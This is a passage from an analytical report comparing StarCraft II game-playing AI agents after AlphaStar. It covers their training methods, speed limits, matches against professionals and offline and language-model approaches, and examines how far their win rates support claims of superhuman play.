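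The bigger problem is that the table gives a much stronger end point than the text supports. The table labels the 21 years "Beginner to superhuman" and puts AI above human level from 2018 onwards. The text ranks MaNa about 13th in a 2018 championship circuit and says that beating him suggests a "broadly high professional level", without implying that AlphaStar was the stronger player overall.

The text is right, but the table's label presents a win over one strong professional as a win over the best players in the world. About 20 years is a fair estimate of the time from beginner to strong professional, at least if we accept AlphaStar's speed advantage over MaNa. The time to surpass the best players must be longer, because the 2018 matches did not show that AI had done so.

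## Have later agents played better than AlphaStar?

Nobody can say for certain, because no later agent appears to have a public ladder rating to compare with AlphaStar's. The strongest candidate is ROA-Star, from the Chinese technology company Tencent. It did about as well as its professional opponents over 65 games, but played only one race on one map. Agents that learn purely from recorded games, and agents built on language models, have demonstrated much less skill.

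### Leagues on a smaller budget

Few labs could afford to run AlphaStar's league, and simply shrinking it did not work. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) report in *TStarBot-X* that when Tencent copied the design at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's learning speed, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks and learned little else.

The problem was the exploiters, agents that look for weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar's exploiters regularly restarted from the network trained by imitation, which kept them looking for new weaknesses. On DeepMind's hardware, a restarted exploiter caught up with the main agent within one training period. On Tencent's hardware, the same amount of training would have taken more than ten days, and shorter periods left the exploiters too weak to be useful opponents.

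Tencent's TStarBot-X started training some exploiters from networks that already specialized in a particular unit or strategy. Others continued training from an earlier exploiter that still won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. Six hand-written rules also nudged the main agent towards obvious responses, such as preparing anti-air defences after seeing flying units.

StarCraft Commander (SCC), from the Beijing company inspir.ai, needed no such rules. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) calls its method agent branching. A new exploiter starts as a copy of the current main agent, and training rewards it both for winning and for following a specific strategy taken from human games. When training rewarded only wins, exploiters rarely discovered the Reaper rush, a common early Terran attack. With branching they learned it well, and the main agent learned to stop it. SCC's training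 also used three main agents instead of one, for variety.

| Agent | Games in league training | Human games used | Parallel games per agent | Days in league | Average APM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar Final | All races, four maps | 971,000 | 16,000 | 44 | 200–259 |
| TStarBot-X | Zerg v Zerg, one map | 309,571 | about 750 | 57 | 232 |
| SCC | Terran v Terran, one map | 105,034 | 1,000 | 58 | about 400 |
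| ROA-Star | Protoss v Protoss, one map | 120,938 | 2,400 | 50 | under 240 |

Much of the saving came from limiting each later agent's league training to one race, playing against the same race on a single map.

TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four ranked players. Two of them normally play races other than Zerg and were ranked in Masters, the league below Grandmaster. They lost all 24 of their games. The other two were Grandmasters who play Zerg, and they won one of their 12 games. That is a strong record, but each Grandmaster played only a few games, and the one who won said the agent was "not good at multitasking".

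SCC beat four ranked players 17–3 while it was still training. In a live event on 21 June 2020, it beat the Chinese professionals TIME and TooDming 2–0 each. Those four wins are not much evidence that SCC was better than the two professionals, since an evenly matched agent would win four games in a row one time in sixteen.

SCC was also fast, with peaks approaching 1,000 APM. It had built-in delays but no explicit cap on its action rate. Wang and colleagues consider its average of 400 APM comparable to that of top humans, and MaNa averaged 390 against AlphaStar. But many human actions are redundant, and many others only move the camera. Liu (2021) calculated in *Rethinking of AlphaStar* that camera moves made up about half of the humans' actions in the Protoss ladder games, compared with a third of AlphaStar's. Excluding camera moves, AlphaStar made 124 effective actions a minute and its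 opponents made 78. TStarBot-X had no camera to move, so its modest APM also understates how much it could do.

DI-star, an open-source agent from SenseTime's OpenDILab project, is harder to judge. SenseTime (2022) announced that the agent had reached "parity with top professional players" after 100 million games in five weeks, but gave no scores. The project's own description, as indexed by Ecosyste.ms, rates the agent only at Master or Grandmaster level, and only in Zerg-versus-Zerg games. It also mentions games against the professional Harstem, but gives no score.

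DI-star's main contribution was public access to its trained agents and training code. SenseTime released both, with a guide to training on a single PC, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can play against the agents. They have to use an old version of StarCraft II, because a March 2022 patch changed the game enough to make the agents play worse. Because of such changes, agents from different years have played slightly different versions of the game.

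### Sixty-five games against professionals

Tencent's next agent, ROA-Star, targeted poor scouting, a weakness that players had complained about in AlphaStar. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues point to AlphaStar's ladder replays, in which Grandmasters easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive cannons built near the enemy base.

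ROA-Star includes a second network, trained on human games, that predicts what the opponent has built or is researching out of sight. During training, the agent receives a reward every 30 seconds if the prediction has become more accurate. This teaches it to scout when and where it will find useful information.

Huang and colleagues also changed the exploiters, which had gradually stopped finding weaknesses in their copy of AlphaStar's league. Half of ROA-Star's exploiters practised strategies that the main agent executed badly, to uncover gaps in its strategic knowledge. Another 30% started from the main agent and refined one of its most successful strategies, to uncover faults in its unit control. The remaining 20% worked the same way as AlphaStar's exploiters.

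After ten days of training, ROA-Star's main agent won 84% of its games against all the agents in the two leagues, and the AlphaStar copy won 70%. Against its worst opponent, ROA-Star won 44%, while the copy won 1%. This is good evidence that the method is better for the same compute, but not that ROA-Star beats AlphaStar Final, which trained for 44 days on far more hardware.

The matches against people are more informative. Three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th among Protoss players, each played 20 games against ROA-Star, in two sessions a week apart. They could study replays between games, and Tencent encouraged them to look for its weaknesses. Two chose to be paid by result, at 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss.

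| Opponent | Rank among Protoss professionals | ROA-Star's wins | ROA-Star's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| herO | 2nd | 3 | 2 |
| Jieshi | 19th | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 25th | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 39th | 10 | 10 |

ROA-Star led all three opponents at first, and its win rate fell as they learned how it played, but it still won 32 of the 60 games. None of the three found a trick that beat it every time. AlphaStar's blind ladder games could not test how well it held up against opponents who had learned how it played.

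ROA-Star won 53% of 60 games, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 41% to 66%. That is about level, and does not support Huang and colleagues' description of it as "superhuman". The reduction in compute was also smaller than the "orders of magnitude" they claim. ROA-Star's main agent learned from 44 billion game steps, about a quarter of the roughly 190 billion used for each AlphaStar agent. AlphaStar trained 12 agents and ROA-Star four, so ROA-Star used roughly 13 times less compute in total.

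ROA-Star's speed limit was also looser than AlphaStar's. It had to wait at least three game frames, about 130 milliseconds, between actions, which allows about 37 actions in five seconds. AlphaStar was limited to 22 on the ladder, though the two teams may count actions differently. The paper describes no camera restriction.

ROA-Star may well be stronger than AlphaStar Final at Protoss against Protoss on its one map. AlphaStar's ladder rating put it slightly below TLO, whereas ROA-Star won as often as it lost against established Protoss specialists. But the two agents have no opponent in common, and nobody has tested ROA-Star against human Terran or Zerg players.

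### Learning only from recordings

DeepMind returned to StarCraft II to study how well an agent can play if it never practises. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) set up a standard test of offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded games. This method matters for tasks where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive.

The recordings come from the Battle.net ladder. Blizzard has released about 20 million games, and DeepMind kept the 1.4 million that were played on suitable versions of the game by players with an MMR above 3,500. Those games total about 30 years of play. Agents may learn only from them, though researchers may run new games to measure progress. Each agent must handle all three races and ten maps, a broader task than any of the league agents above attempted.

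A finished agent plays seven fixed opponents: the built-in elite bot and six reference agents that DeepMind trained for the purpose. The results give an Elo rating, with the elite bot set at 1,000, and a robustness score, which is in effect the agent's win rate against its hardest opponent.

The simplest reference agent uses behaviour cloning, the kind of imitation that produced AlphaStar Supervised. Its training input includes the human player's MMR, so during play DeepMind can set that input to the maximum to prompt it for expert moves. A refined version trains further on top players' wins, as AlphaStar Supervised did. Both agents only imitate players and can't identify which of a player's actions helped to win.

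Actor-critic methods try to do that. They train a policy, which chooses actions, and a critic V, which estimates how well the game is going for the player. For an action that takes the game from position s to position s′, they calculate

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ends, and γ is a discount just below 1. A positive δ means that the action turned out better than the critic expected, so training makes it more likely. A negative δ makes it less likely. The size of each change also depends on how likely the new policy is to take the action, compared with the human players.

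Normally the critic keeps learning to evaluate the latest policy. In offline training, there are no new games to correct the critic's errors, and the agent improved at first but then got worse. To fix this, DeepMind trained the critic on the human games and then froze it.

The third approach adapts MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses the predictions to look ahead. StarCraft II offers about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so the agent considers only about 20 promising ones. Looking ahead during play made it stronger. When DeepMind also trained it on the results of looking ahead, the agent ended up repeating a few actions whose value it overestimated.

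| Agent | Elo | Win rate against most difficult opponent | Win rate against elite bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar Final | 2,968 | 100% | 100% |
| MuZero with look-ahead | 1,578 | 50% | 95% |
| Actor-critic, best version | 1,563 | 43% | 97% |
| AlphaStar Supervised, one refined network per race | 1,545 | 44% | 94% |
| Refined behaviour cloning | 1,485 | 36% | 95% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1,380 | 25% | 88% |
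| AlphaStar Supervised, one network for all races | 1,171 | 8% | 75% |

Several standard offline methods did no better than behaviour cloning, and deep Q-learning, a well-known method for Atari games, never beat the elite bot. Mathieu and colleagues blame the huge number of possible actions, most of which never appear in the recordings. They also blame the fact that winning is a weak signal of good play, since the winner of a game between two amateurs would still lose to the loser of a game between two professionals.

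### What 90% against AlphaStar means

In the paper's best-known result, its top agent won 90% of its games against AlphaStar's behaviour-cloning agent. Under the MMR formula, a 90% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 730 points. Adding that to AlphaStar Supervised's average ladder rating of 3,699 would give a rating of roughly 4,400.

But the agent that lost those games was a version retrained as a single network for all three races, with an Elo of 1,171, not the one DeepMind had rated on the ladder. The ladder agent had a separate network for each race, refined on games by top players, as the survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) also describes. That design matches the version rated 1,545, which was only 33 points below the best offline agent.

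A lead of 33 Elo points means winning about 55% of games, which is equivalent to a lead of about 70 points under the MMR formula. The best offline agent would then have an MMR of around 3,770, in roughly the top 15% of ranked players (this report's estimate, not the paper's). AlphaStar Final averaged about 6,050 over its three races, nearly 2,300 points higher. With that gap, the offline agent would win fewer than one game in a thousand.

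The estimate could easily be wrong by a few hundred points, because it assumes that an agent's results against other programs predict its results against people. Most of those programs learned from the same recordings, so an agent might do well by exploiting mistakes that they share but humans do not make. People also use strategies that none of the seven opponents would try. Still, an error of that size would not bring the agent close to Grandmaster.

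AlphaStar Final's lead came from training by trial and error, with several orders of magnitude more computing power.

### Language models as players

In 2023, Ma and colleagues introduced TextStarCraft II, which lets a language model play through text. Software describes the state of the game in words, the model outputs broad commands such as which unit to train or when to attack, and ordinary code carries them out. Their method, Chain of Summarization, condenses the descriptions so that the model can keep up. The model does not control individual units, a skill that accounted for much of AlphaStar's strength.

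The opponents have been correspondingly weak. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) presents EpicStar, an agent with a working memory, and tests it against built-in bots at levels 5 and 6. SCC beat the level 7 elite bot in 97% of games after imitation learning alone.

EpicStar's reported win rates include 65% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Chain of Summarization's include 55% with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 60% with GPT-4-Turbo. In a test of 40 games, the margin of error on these win rates is about 15 percentage points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do.

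A language model can also act as an adviser, as in *Adaptive Command* (2025), where it adjusts a StarCraft II agent's policy during the game. This arrangement could leave fast unit control to a conventional agent, but the results would reflect the strength of both the model and the agent.

### Why the results do not form a trend

| Agent | Blind ladder rating | Games against people who knew their opponent | Games against programs |
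|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | None | 10–0 against TLO and MaNa | 94% for MaNa's opponents against TLO's |
| AlphaStar Final, 2019 | 5,835 to 6,275 | None published | 100% against the elite bot |
| TStarBot-X, 2020 | None | 35–1 against unnamed ranked players | 90% against the elite bot, before league training |
| SCC, 2020 | None | 4–0 against TIME and TooDming | At least 96% against the strongest cheating bot |
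| DI-star, 2022 | None | Played Harstem, no score published | None published |
| ROA-Star, 2023 | None | 3–2 against herO, 32–28 against three others | 84% against agents from two leagues |
| AlphaStar Unplugged, 2023 | None | None | 95% against the elite bot |
| EpicStar, 2026 | None | None | 65% against a level 5 or 6 bot |

Only the last column has an entry for nearly every agent, but it is the least useful for comparing strong ones. AlphaStar Final's MMR is more than 2,000 points higher than the best offline agent's estimated 3,770, but its win rate against the elite bot is only five percentage points higher, at 100% compared with 95%.

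The matches against people are more demanding, but their scores are hard to compare because each agent faced different opponents and usually played a different race on a different map. SCC won 4–0 and ROA-Star won 32–28, but ROA-Star's opponents each had 20 games to find its weaknesses, while SCC's each had two.

The ladder column is empty mostly because the later teams lacked access to Battle.net. Han, Wang and Huang and their colleagues all explain that they could not use it, since that requires Blizzard's permission. DeepMind had Blizzard as a partner.

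Teams have rarely tried to beat the very best players. AlphaStar met some of them on the ladder and seldom won, and its exhibition games against Serral took place under disputed conditions. Among the later agents, ROA-Star came closest to such an attempt in its match with herO. Huang and colleagues rank him second among Protoss players, but that ranking is apparently based on his results against other Protoss players and does not establish that he was in the overall top ten.

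ROA-Star won three of its five games against herO, winning the first best-of-three 2–0 and losing the second 2–1. This doesn't show that it was the better player, because an agent that normally won only 40% of its games against him would win at least three out of five almost a third of the time. The Metaculus question about an AI beating a top-10 player closed in November 2023 without a recorded win, and there doesn't appear to have been a clear one between then and December 2026.
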